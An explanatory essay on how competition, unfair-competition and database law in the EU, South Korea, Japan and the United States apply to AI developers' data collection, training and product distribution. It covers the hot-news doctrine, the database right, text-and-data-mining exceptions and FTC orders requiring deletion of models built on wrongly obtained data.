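# How competition, unfair-competition and database law constrain AI developers

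## The three kinds of law and where they touch an AI company

Competition law protects markets from cartels and from firms with too much power, unfair-competition law protects businesses from dishonest or free-riding rivals, and database law protects the money people spend on collecting information. All three predate modern AI. Publishers, rival companies and public authorities now use them against frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and against the search engines, phones and messaging services through which those models reach users. Most of the cases come from the European Union, South Korea, Japan and the United States, though the United Kingdom acted first on some points.

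Safety regulation, such as the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models or California's SB 53, targets dangers from the models themselves. The economic laws apply when a rival, a supplier or a customer has been wronged, so a company can break them with a harmless model as easily as with a dangerous one. The question is whether laws with this narrower purpose can still constrain frontier AI development more than safety regulation does, and with what side effects.

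### What each law protects

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, covers cartels, harmful mergers and the misuse of market power. The American case against Microsoft is an example of misuse. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, Microsoft kept its monopoly over operating systems by putting its own browser into every copy of Windows and making rival browsers technically hard to use. Several disputes of 2026 involve similar facts, with an AI assistant in place of the browser.

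In a case of this kind, the claimant must identify a market, show that the firm holds real power in it, and show that the firm misused that power. Public authorities bring most such cases. In the EU, according to the textbook chapter *Competition law*, the European Commission, national competition authorities and national courts all enforce the ban on abuse of dominance. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) and the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) do the same in their countries. Private parties have a larger role in American law. According to an archived FTC fact sheet, anyone harmed by a violation may sue for three times the loss and ask for a court order against the practice.

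Competition authorities can do more than impose fines. The Korean instalment of Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that the KFTC closed a case about YouTube in December 2025 without a formal sanction. Instead, Google agreed to sell a cheaper video-only subscription in Korea, hold its price for at least a year, and pay 30 billion won into a fund for Korean music. Authorities can also order a firm to share data with rivals or give them access to a phone's functions, and these orders matter most to AI companies.

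Unfair-competition law covers disputes between individual businesses, whatever their market share. Suppose a company runs its own weather stations and sells forecasts to farmers, and a chatbot maker copies the forecasts every hour and sells them to the same farmers. Copyright may not help, because nobody can hold copyright in a temperature. A misappropriation claim might still succeed, because it concerns taking the valuable results of someone else's investment to compete with them. The forecaster would have to prove the investment, the taking, and whatever the local law requires to make the taking unfair. If it won, the court could award damages and forbid further copying. Courts in some countries are much more receptive to such claims than courts in others.

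The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) gives this lack of a common European unfair-competition law as one reason for creating a database right. To qualify, the maker of a database has to show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The maker can then stop others from extracting the whole or a substantial part, or from making it available to the public. "Extraction" means transfer to another medium, even a temporary one, and "substantial" can refer to quantity or quality. Repeated and systematic copying of small parts also infringes the right if it conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests.

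If a property website in Lyon pays staff to gather and check flat listings, and an AI developer's crawler copies most of them, the website can sue. It need not prove that the developer competes with it, because the directive also covers any user who significantly damages the website's investment. Protection lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term, so a website that keeps its listings up to date may hold the right for much longer. Only makers established in the EU benefit, unless the EU has made an agreement with another country. The right does not extend to the facts themselves, so the developer could send its own staff to collect the same listings. Since 2019 EU law has also allowed anyone with lawful access to mine a database for text and data unless the maker has expressly reserved that use, so a claim over training data may depend on whether the website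 posted a reservation in time.

The Database Directive leaves remedies to the member states, which offer injunctions and damages. Under a 2004 directive, their courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which for an AI developer could mean deleting a dataset. Sganga (2023), in *Sui generis protection of non-creative databases*, calls the sui generis right a "worldwide novelty" and the most disputed provision of the Database Directive.

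### From data to distribution

All three kinds of law can apply to the first stage of building an AI product, collecting data. When a developer's crawler copies web pages in bulk, this may be extraction under the database right and misappropriation under unfair-competition law. Either claim is hard to prove. *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Zheng, 2025) notes that recent language models train on billions to trillions of tokens (fragments of text), and that many developers disclose little beyond the fact that they mix public and proprietary sources. A database maker who cannot see the training set has to infer from the model's answers or from server logs that it includes a substantial part of the database.

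Competition law applies at this step only when the party collecting or holding the data is powerful. A publisher can block another AI company's crawler without losing anything in search, but if it blocks Google's search crawler, it also disappears from Google's results (Singh 2026, *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*). Merger control can also restrict how companies use data. When the Korean shopping site Gmarket formed a joint venture with Alibaba's AliExpress in 2025, the KFTC ordered the two, for three years, to keep their Korean customers' data technically separate and not to use each other's in cross-border online retail.

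Competition law applies in principle to computing power, whereas database law and unfair-competition law do not, because nobody is copying anything. Zheng describes data and computing power as the two inputs that decide who holds power over the AI supply chain, and reports that the EU, the United States and China have all opened investigations at the computing-power level, with Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies concerned. Mergers between suppliers are also reviewed, and in 2025 the KFTC let the chip-design software companies Synopsys and Ansys combine only after requiring each to sell a product line. But the deals by which large technology companies finance AI developers, often partly with computing power, have so far gone through unchanged. Malloch, Green and Rudra, writing for the law firm Linklaters in July 2026, count several detailed reviews of such partnerships in the UK and the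 EU, all of which ended in unconditional clearance.

These laws affect training less than any other step. Copying a protected database into a training set may be unlawful, but none of the three kinds of law limits the size of a training run or the capability of the resulting model. If a developer trains on licensed or freely available material, only an agreement with rival developers about their training would raise a question under these laws, specifically the rules on cartels.

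Once a model is released, its answers can create further legal risk. A chatbot that reproduces a large part of a database for its users may be making it available to the public, which is a separate infringement from the original copying. A developer whose chatbot draws readers away from a publisher by summarising its articles risks an unfair-competition claim. Competition authorities sometimes act at this stage under other powers. The Italian authority, which also enforces consumer law, closed investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral AI and NOVA AI in April 2026 after the companies promised to be clearer about the risk that their systems generate false information.

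Competition law constrains AI companies most in how they distribute their products. Perkins Coie's *The Bug* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, describes EU scrutiny spreading from inputs such as computing power and data to the way companies build AI into products that people already use. A new model seldom dominates any market, but the search engine, phone system or messaging app that carries it may have dominated one for years, so an authority can often start from an earlier finding of market power. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI search answers, the text that a model writes above or instead of the list of links. In June 2026 it imposed interim measures (temporary orders made during an investigation) on Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants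 equally effective access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses.

### Unfair terms and excluded rivals

The Commission's Google investigation contains two complaints. The first is that Google may put rival AI models at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to publishers' and YouTube content, which lawyers call exclusion. The second is that Google may have imposed unfair terms on publishers by using their work in AI search answers without paying them or letting them refuse. This is exploitation, and it would wrong the publishers even if no rival AI company existed. What publishers can achieve under a legal system depends largely on whether it punishes exploitation.

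EU law expressly prohibits exploitation by dominant firms. *Article 102* (2016) of the EU's consolidated treaty, which bans abuse of a dominant position, lists "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions" as its first example. In practice the Commission has focused mostly on exclusion, and *Exploitative Abuses* (Monti and de Streel, 2023) gives reasons why it should be slow to change. High prices or bad terms attract new competitors, so an authority that corrects them may discourage entry. Large profits also encourage firms to take risks. Unfairness is hard to define, which leaves companies unsure what is lawful, and an authority that rewrites one contract may have to keep supervising later ones. Monti and de Streel conclude that the standard for intervention should in principle be higher for exploitation than for most exclusion.

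Monti and de Streel wrote with funding from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, though their arguments are standard in competition economics. Those arguments depend heavily on the assumption that new entrants will erode a dominant firm's position. This has been slow to happen in general search, where Google still handles 89.2 per cent of queries by the figure Singh cites. When the weaker party is a supplier, harsh terms can also reduce the supplier's investment. They also allow that there are exceptional markets in which competition law is the only remedy.

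South Korea and Japan go further than the EU by prohibiting abuse of a superior bargaining position, which means imposing unfair terms on a partner who depends on you. The authority need not prove dominance. In August 2025 the KFTC fined two hotel-booking apps, Yeogiotte and Yanolja, 1 billion and 540 million won. The apps had let discount coupons expire without refunding the motel owners who, in the KFTC's view, had already paid for them through advertising fees. Each app had only about 30 per cent of users, which might well have been too few to prove dominance. The deciding factor was the motels' dependence, since between 80 and 95 per cent of them used the apps and took around two thirds of their revenue through apps of this kind. The Japanese instalment of Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports a similar order against Harley-Davidson Japan, which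 had pressed dealers into sales targets without real negotiation. Such a rule could in principle reach an AI developer with a modest market share if some group of businesses had come to depend on it. Critics in Korea worry that the rule is too broad, because it lets the authority intervene without showing that competition has suffered.

American monopoly law mostly targets conduct that excludes competitors. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization. According to the FTC, this requires monopoly power, which courts seldom find below a 50 per cent market share, and improper conduct that won or preserved that power. Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) notes that the section does not cover a monopoly that a firm acquired and kept by lawful means. The section also does not regulate the price such a firm charges. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme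 Court called the charging of monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system", in a passage that Schoen quotes in the *New York University Law Review*.

A publisher who thinks Google's terms are unfair therefore has to challenge them on another ground, such as tying, in which a seller supplies one product only to buyers who accept another. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington dismissed three such suits between March and September 2026. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in the September ruling Mehta expressed some sympathy for the creators but held that antitrust law cannot substitute for legislation. Singh argues that a government case on a different theory could still succeed.

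The FTC has a broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Private parties cannot sue under Section 5. The FTC has used the ban on unfair or deceptive practices to make companies delete models trained on wrongly obtained personal data.

### Duties that apply in advance

Cases about abuse take years, and in a fast market the harm may be permanent by the time a ruling arrives. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids much of that delay. The Commission designates certain large platforms as gatekeepers, which must then follow a list of duties. To enforce a duty, the Commission has to show that the gatekeeper broke it, but doesn't have to prove abuse. The July 2026 order on Android came under this law, as did a second order that requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines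 and AI chatbots.

The DMA's list of duties covers only problems that its drafters foresaw. When the Commission opened its Google investigation, Commissioner Teresa Ribera said that parts of it "could have worked" under the DMA but that the older law on abuse was "much more effective", because it allowed a more complete view of conduct that did not fit the listed duties. The DMA also binds only designated services, so a developer with no designated platform has no duties under it. The Commission's April 2026 review left open the possibility of designating AI services as "virtual assistants", a category written with Siri and Alexa in mind.

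Britain's system is more flexible. Its Competition and Markets Authority designates a firm and then writes rules for that firm, and it has already written rules on publishers' content in Google's AI search answers. Japan has a narrower law for smartphone software, under which the JFTC designated the first companies in March 2025. The United States has no equivalent.

### The statutes side by side

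| | Competition law | Unfair-competition law | Database right |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU; Digital Markets Act | No general EU statute; national laws such as Germany's Act against Unfair Competition | Directive 96/9/EC |
| South Korea | Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act, Articles 5 (dominance) and 45 (unfair trade practices) | Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act | Copyright Act, chapter on database producers |
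| Japan | Antimonopoly Act, Articles 2 and 19; Smartphone Software Competition Act | Unfair Competition Prevention Act | None; the Copyright Act covers only creative databases |
| United States | Sherman Act, Section 2; FTC Act, Section 5 | No general federal statute; state misappropriation law | None; the Copyright Act covers only original selection or arrangement |

Korea's and Japan's bans on abusing a superior bargaining position belong to their competition statutes, though they sound like unfair-competition law. A public authority enforces the bans. Each country also has a separate Unfair Competition Prevention Act, under which an injured business can itself go to court.

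Of the jurisdictions in the table, the United States offers the least protection. If an American company's collected facts end up in somebody else's AI model and copyright does not cover the material, the company cannot rely on a database right or a general law against unfair terms. Unless a contract helps, it is left mostly with the doctrine of misappropriation, which dates from a dispute between two news agencies that the Supreme Court decided in 1918.

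## 1918 to 2022: rules against copying other people's collected information

The two agencies were the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of about 950 newspapers, and the International News Service (INS), a company that sold news to about 400. When the US Supreme Court decided *International News Service v. The Associated Press* in 1918, AP was spending about $3.5 million a year on its service and INS more than $2 million. AP's members on the east coast posted stories on public bulletin boards and printed them in early editions. INS copied the stories, sometimes rewrote them, and telegraphed them to its customers in the west, where the day started several hours later. Those customers could print AP's news as soon as AP's western members did, and occasionally sooner.

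AP held no copyright in the stories, and INS argued that anyone may use a published fact for any purpose. The Supreme Court agreed with respect to ordinary readers, but held that news was "quasi property" between competing news sellers. AP had paid to gather the news, and INS was "endeavoring to reap where it has not sown". The majority reasoned that gathering news would become unprofitable if rivals could do this freely. INS only had to wait until the news had lost its commercial value before copying it. The majority also found nothing unfair in the agencies' habit of using a rival's story as a tip for their own reporting.

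Justices Holmes and Brandeis disagreed with this reasoning. Holmes thought INS's only wrong was passing off AP's work as its own, which it could have avoided by crediting AP. Brandeis, who dissented outright, thought knowledge becomes "free as the air to common use" once its owner has shared it, unless public policy demands an exception. He wanted legislators to decide on new exceptions.

### How copyright law displaced most of the doctrine

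In 1938 the Supreme Court largely abandoned general federal common law, the judge-made law on which the 1918 ruling rested, and the ruling was no longer binding. State courts kept applying the idea. New York's judges applied it most broadly, and in 1950 one of them used it to stop a company from recording the Metropolitan Opera's radio broadcasts and selling the records. The judge described the doctrine as a protection against "any form of commercial immorality".

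Congress narrowed the state doctrine in 1976 when it added section 301 to the Copyright Act. Under this section, federal copyright law displaces, or "preempts", a state claim when the material is of a type that copyright covers, such as writing or recorded broadcasts, and the claim forbids the same acts that copyright controls, such as copying and distribution.

In *NBA v. Motorola, Inc.* (1997), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that facts inside a copyrightable work fall within the subject matter of copyright law even though copyright does not protect them. Congress left those facts free on purpose, and a state that protected them would undo that choice. This is a serious obstacle to state-law claims against AI developers, because nearly everything a crawler copies is part of some piece of writing.

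A state claim can still survive if it requires proof of something beyond copying, which courts call an extra element. The congressional report on the 1976 law gave the example of a competitor who systematically takes "hot" news, and added that this could include updates from scientific, business or financial databases. The Second Circuit turned the example into a list. A hot-news claim survives only where:

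1. the claimant spent money to generate or gather the information;
2. the information is time-sensitive;
3. the defendant is free-riding on the claimant's effort;
4. the defendant competes directly with a product or service of the claimant;
5. free-riding of this kind would weaken the incentive to produce the product so much that its existence or quality would be in substantial danger.

The case concerned a $200 pager that showed basketball scores with a delay of two or three minutes. Motorola's partner, STATS, employed people to follow the games on television or radio and type in what happened. The league won an injunction in the lower court and lost it on appeal. The scores were time-sensitive, and the league was planning its own pager service, but Motorola and STATS were not free-riding because they paid for their own reporters and network. The judges added that copying scores from the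 league's future pager would have been free-riding.

The Second Circuit's *Barclays Capital Inc v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc* (2011) narrowed the claim further. Three investment banks spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on share research. They sent their recommendations to clients before the stock exchange opened, and earned commissions when those clients traded through them. A small news service, Fly, obtained the recommendations and published them to subscribers who paid $25 to $50 a month. The banks said that Fly was destroying the business that paid for the research. The lower court had ordered Fly to hold back each recommendation for between half an hour and several hours.

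The appeals court reversed the order. It held that unfairness alone cannot save a claim from preemption, and that new technology often destroys business models without breaking the law. It also found no free-riding. Fly credited each recommendation to the bank that made it, as Holmes would have required, and about half of its 28 employees worked on gathering and publishing the information. Most importantly, the banks had created the recommendations, whereas AP had collected news about events in the world. The judges compared reporting that a bank had upgraded a share to reporting who won a Tony Award.

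Google and Twitter asked the court in *Barclays* to abolish the hot-news claim. The judges said an earlier ruling of their own court prevented this, but they declined to treat the five elements as a binding test, partly because the 1997 opinion had described the required harm in different ways. In one passage a threat to the product's quality was enough, and in another its "very existence" had to be at stake. A claimant today cannot be sure which standard applies.

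Website owners can instead rely on contract, by forbidding copying in their terms of use. In 1996 another appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings sold on disc, even though no copyright covered the listings. But in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by Genius, a song lyrics website that accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. The court held that copyright law preempted this claim too. American case law therefore conflicts on whether a website's terms bind a crawler.

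### Europe's database right

The European Union's Database Directive protects databases whether or not the information in them is recent. Protection lasts fifteen years from the January after the maker completes the database, or from the January after first publication if the maker publishes it within that time. The right covers any collection of independent items that is arranged methodically and lets users look up each item individually, whether or not copyright protects the collection or its contents. Because the right depends on substantial investment, the source of the information in the database matters a great deal.

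In 2004, the European Court of Justice decided in a group of cases about sport what kind of investment counts. The British Horseracing Board ran a database of races and horses that cost £4 million a year to assemble, according to the case digest *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. The bookmaker William Hill took the lists of runners from newspapers and a subscription service and put them on its betting site. The court's press release *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents of a football fixture list* (2004) explains that investment in "obtaining" the contents means money spent on finding and collecting existing information, not on creating it.

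The Board itself decided which horses would run in which race and when, so the lists were by-products of organising racing. The court treated even the checks on a horse's identity and owner as part of creating the data. Football leagues lost for the same reason, and their lists of about 2,000 matches a season received no protection. A maker who creates data can qualify only by proving a separate investment in collecting, checking or presenting it.

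As in *Barclays*, the court was unwilling to protect facts that the claimant had created, although the two courts applied different laws and neither relied on the other. Both may have been concerned that an exclusive right over such a fact would give its creator a monopoly, because nobody else can independently collect the date of a race or a bank's opinion. AI developers therefore face weak claims over a railway's own timetable or a marketplace's own sales records, but a strong claim over a directory that someone compiled from outside sources.

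The 2004 rulings also explained how to measure a "substantial part" of a database. A part can be substantial in quantity, which a court judges by comparing the volume taken with the database's total volume, or in quality, which depends on how much investment went into obtaining, checking or presenting the items taken. William Hill's taking was not substantial by either measure, because it was a tiny fraction of the database and the Board had made no separate investment in it. William Hill took more data before every race, but repeated small takings break the rule only if they could add up to the whole database or a substantial part of it, and William Hill's could not.

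Seventeen years later the court, by then called the CJEU, added a requirement of harm in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). A Latvian jobs website had sued a search engine for job advertisements, which regularly copied the site's contents to its own server, let users search the copy, and linked to the original advertisements. The judges held that this was both extraction and re-utilisation, the directive's term for making contents available to the public, even though anyone could read the site for free.

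The court then held that the maker can forbid such acts only if they endanger its chance of recovering its investment through the normal operation of the database. It reasoned that aggregators help people find information and compare offers, so the law must balance the maker's interest against that of users and competitors who want to build new products. It left the Latvian court to decide whether the search engine threatened the jobs site's income.

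This went further than earlier case law, which had mentioned lost income mostly as a reason to read the right broadly. In 2013 the court had ruled against a search engine that passed its users' queries to other sites in real time, because it came close to a "parasitical competing product". Husovec and Derclaye argue in *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis right's infringement test* (2021) that the Latvian ruling redefined the right. Minero Alejandre, in *Data mining, sui generis right and aggregators* (2022), likewise describes infringement as creating a risk that the maker will lose income. The database right has thus moved closer to the law of misappropriation. One difference is that a European maker has to show only a risk to its investment, while an American claimant has to show a threat to the product itself.

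The European Commission's evaluations in 2005 and 2018 found no proof that the right had increased investment in databases. That weakens the case for a strict reading and may help explain why the court added a further condition.

The European directive voids any contract term that stops a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts of a protected database. In 2015, in Ryanair's case against a price-comparison site, the court held that this limit does not apply to databases protected by neither copyright nor the database right. An airline whose flight data have neither protection may therefore restrict copying through its terms of use more freely than the maker of a protected database can.

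### The exceptions for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Both apply to the database right as well as to copyright. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine material to which they have lawful access, for scientific research. Database makers cannot opt out of it, and any contract term that conflicts with it is unenforceable.

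Commercial AI developers use Article 4 because it allows mining for any purpose. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Rightholders who opt out must do so "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means in machine-readable form. The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. In practice, many sites use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages.

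The exception covers extraction but not re-utilisation, so a developer may rely on Article 4 to copy and analyse a database, but not to reproduce a substantial part of it in a chatbot's answers. The lawsuits over AI training that began in 2023 raise the question of whether the definition covers everything that happens during training.

The database right arises automatically, but a maker has to opt out of text and data mining before a crawler copies the database. A company that learned about AI training only in 2023 may have lost its claim over copies that developers lawfully made earlier.

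### South Korea: a database right and a general clause

South Korea has had a database right since 2003. The Copyright Act protects anyone who has made a substantial investment in producing a database, or in updating, checking or supplementing its contents. The right lasts five years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term for the updated part. The producer can forbid others to copy, distribute or transmit the whole or a substantial part of the database. As in Europe, repeated or systematic copying of smaller parts can also infringe the right.

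JobKorea, a recruitment website, sued its rival Saramin for crawling its job advertisements and republishing them. The trial court ruled for JobKorea in 2016 under unfair-competition law. The Seoul High Court also ruled for JobKorea in 2017, but under the database right, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. Saramin was a particularly unsympathetic defendant because it offered the same service to the same employers and job seekers.

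The hotel-booking app Yeogiotte used an automated program to collect accommodation information from the server behind another booking app, Yanolja. Infringing the database right is also a crime in Korea, and prosecutors charged Yeogiotte's former chief executive. In May 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. It did not consider the copied information a substantial part of the database, because Yeogiotte had taken between three and eight of roughly fifty types of information and much of it was already public.

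Yanolja nevertheless won the civil case. A trial court awarded it 1 billion won in 2021, and the Seoul High Court upheld the award in August 2022, three months after the acquittal. Its claim succeeded under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act's catch-all clause, which has been in force since 2014. The clause forbids a business to use the results of another person's substantial investment or effort without permission, in a way that is contrary to fair commercial practice and harms that person's economic interests.

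In 2020 Korea's Supreme Court explained how to apply the clause in a dispute over golf simulators that reproduced real courses. Judges first ask whether the achievement has economic value and attracts customers, and whether it is in the public domain. Then they consider whether the parties compete or are likely to soon, what is customary in the trade, and whether the defendant's product could replace the claimant's. These factors resemble the American ones, but Korean judges weigh them together, so a claimant who is weak on one may still win. Korea also has no equivalent of preemption that would routinely defeat such a claim.

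A separate data clause took effect in April 2022. It covers technical or business information, other than trade secrets, that a company supplies as a business to particular recipients and that it accumulates and manages electronically in substantial amounts. The clause forbids obtaining such data by theft, deception or unauthorised access, misusing it in breach of a contract, and breaking the technical measures that protect it. It was designed for data that companies sell or share with partners, so the operator of a public website generally has to rely on the database right or the catch-all clause.

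### Japan: protection for data behind a gate

Since July 2019, Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act has protected what the official English translation calls "shared data with limited access". Japan chose this protection instead of a general database right. The holder must provide the data regularly to specific persons, have accumulated a significant amount of it electronically, and control access electronically, for example with passwords. Typical cases are detailed maps for self-driving cars and machine readings that several manufacturers pool.

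The law forbids obtaining such data by theft, fraud or other wrongful means and then using it or passing it on. It also applies to a customer who received the data lawfully but uses it in serious breach of duty, and to a buyer who knew the seller had obtained it wrongfully. This last rule could apply to an AI developer who knowingly buys a stolen dataset. The holder can seek an injunction and damages, but there are no criminal penalties.

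An openly published web page usually fails the law's first condition, because the site provides it to everyone rather than to specific persons. Paying subscribers do count as specific persons, however many there are, but the law also does not protect data identical to information that the public can get for free. If a company packages its own free web pages into a file and sells it, the file may therefore have no protection.

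General tort law once filled some of this gap. In 2001 the Tokyo District Court found a software company liable for copying a rival's database of vehicles, even though the database was not creative enough for copyright. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court awarded the newspaper Yomiuri about 240,000 yen against a company that copied its online headlines while they were fresh. That ruling is close to the American hot-news idea.

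Japan's Supreme Court made such claims much harder in 2011, in a case about a television station that had broadcast part of a North Korean film. It held that using a work outside copyright protection is not a tort unless it harms an interest other than those copyright law protects. This rule resembles American preemption.

### One crawler, four laws

Suppose a website carries 1 million listings of flats for rent. Its staff collect them from landlords and agents, check them and sort them into categories, and anyone can read them for free. An AI developer's crawler copies 200,000 of the listings once, and the developer uses them to train a general-purpose chatbot. Assume the website, the developer and the copying are all in the country whose law applies.

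In the United States, the site can easily prove that it spent money gathering the listings. It can also argue that the developer is free-riding, since the crawler took finished listings and the developer contacted no landlords. Because the site collected the information rather than creating it, its position is closer to AP's than to that of the banks in *Barclays*. But the claim fails on the other elements. A flat may be off the market within weeks, so the information is no longer fresh by the time a model is ready. A general chatbot trained on old listings does not compete directly with a rental site, and one crawl hardly threatens the site's existence. Without those elements, copyright law preempts the claim, and the site must rely on its terms of use or a copyright claim.

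Under EU law, the site probably holds a database right, because it spent money on collecting and checking listings that landlords had supplied. Copying them to the developer's server is extraction. The crawler took 200,000 of the 1 million listings, or 20 per cent. The Court of Justice has never fixed a percentage that counts as substantial, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted 10 per cent in a 2010 dispute over reviews of dentists. Taking the listings in smaller portions would not help the developer much, because the cumulative effect counts. A crawler that copied 20,000 new listings a week would have the same 200,000 after ten weeks.

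Under the mining exception, the extraction was lawful if the site had posted no machine-readable reservation when the crawler arrived, provided that training counts as mining and the developer deletes the copies when it no longer needs them. If the site had reserved its rights, it still has to show a risk to its investment, which is difficult because landlords will keep paying for advertisements and tenants will keep visiting the site. Its best argument is that it could have sold the developer a licence. The developer can answer that every copier could have bought a licence, so if that loss were enough, all copying would meet the harm test. The site's argument is much stronger if it already sells data licences, because the lost income then comes from its normal business.

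In Korea, the site can rely on the database right if it invested substantially in the past five years. Copying 20 per cent of the listings in full looks like copying a substantial part. The acquittal in the Yanolja case suggests a different answer if the crawler took only some of the information in each listing. If each listing had fifty fields and the crawler copied five, it would have taken 1 million of 50 million entries, or 2 per cent. Korean law in 2022 had no exception specifically for data mining, so the developer would have to argue fair use, which applies to databases as well as to copyright works. The data clause does not help the site, because the site's pages are open to everyone. The catch-all clause might help, though it would count against the site that a chatbot and a rental site do not compete. Of the four legal systems, Korea's gives the site the best chance.

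In Japan, the site would have little basis for a claim. It provides its listings to the general public, so they are not shared data with limited access. It could claim copyright in the database only if the selection or arrangement were creative, and a complete list sorted by district and rent is unlikely to qualify. After the 2011 ruling, a tort claim would need a separate wrong, such as crawling so heavy that the site stopped working. The result would change if the site put its listings behind a password for paying estate agents and the developer got in with a false account.

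Suppose that the developer also has the chatbot fetch new listings every hour and show them to people looking for a flat. In the United States, the dispute now depends on whether this endangers the site's survival or quality, because the information is fresh and the chatbot competes directly with the site. In the EU, Article 4 does not cover showing a substantial part of the listings to the public, and the site can point to tenants who no longer visit it. In Korea, the developer's conduct begins to resemble Saramin's. In Japan, the listings are still free to read, and the site would have to argue, as Yomiuri did in 2005, that the developer is taking the benefit of its work while it is fresh. A Supreme Court ruling is much less favourable to that argument.

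## 2019 to 2025: orders over personal data, including orders to delete models

The rental site would be suing to protect its own investment, and the trained model might stay in use even if the site won. Regulators protecting people's personal data have sometimes gone further. Since 2019, the FTC has required several companies to destroy wrongly obtained personal data and the algorithms they built from it, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. By January 2024, an FTC official was calling it a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

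The orders rest on the consumer-protection half of Section 5 of the FTC Act, not on its ban on unfair methods of competition, so the FTC does not have to define a market or show that a rival lost business. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

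### Four deletion orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted to sell American campaigns personality profiles of voters. In 2014 it paid for a Facebook app whose users answered a survey for a few dollars. Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who ran the app, used the answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from the pages a person had "liked". He then applied it to the users' friends, who had never seen the survey. Half the participants at first refused access to their profiles, so the app began promising not to download names or other identifying information, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs.

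Commissioner Phillips wrote in *Opinion of the Commission* that the data came from 250,000 to 270,000 app users and 50 to 65 million of their friends, at least 30 million of them identifiable people in the United States. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from it, even in part. The company had been bankrupt for eighteen months by then and did not contest the case. After press reports in 2015, Kogan and an affiliate of the company had assured Facebook that they had deleted everything, but Phillips found that other people or companies still held the data or models based on it.

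The second case concerned a working AI business, Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever that about 12 million people had installed. Everalbum told users that it applied face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but until April 2019 the feature was on by default for most of them, and they could not switch it off. It also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos between 2017 and 2019 and combined them with public images to make four training datasets. It sold the face recognition technology developed with the last dataset to business customers for uses such as security and access control.

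The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave Everalbum ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data of Ever users. This included even the fourth model, for which the company had used only photos of users who had agreed to face recognition. Everalbum had closed the app in September 2020, but it stayed in business and later renamed itself Paravision. In its 2022 compliance report, it told the FTC that it had made the required deletions, and that the technology it now sold had never used Ever data and ranked among the best in vendor tests. So a face-recognition company could apparently replace its training data within a couple of years.

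Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". Biometric Update reported that he contrasted it with earlier settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained data.

In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to a children's weight-loss app. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered the app to children as young as eight and collected their food intake, activity and weight without proper parental consent. The app had more than 279,500 users between 2014 and early 2020, at least 18,600 of whom had given an age under 13, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022). Breaking the federal children's privacy rule counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Section 5 and, unlike most first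 offences under that section, carries a fine. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the unlawfully collected data and any algorithms derived from it. The FTC did not identify a particular algorithm when it announced the settlement.

The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned the use of a model more than the collection of data. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid ran face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. Its database held tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, and false alarms were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. The FTC charged that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this harm. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years, to delete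 the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell its suppliers to do the same. It disputed the FTC's account and, in a statement reported by VentureBeat, described a pilot in a limited number of stores that had ended more than three years earlier.

These four cases are weak precedents for litigation against a large AI company because no judge had to decide, over a company's objections, whether the FTC may order the destruction of a model. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, and the other three settled.

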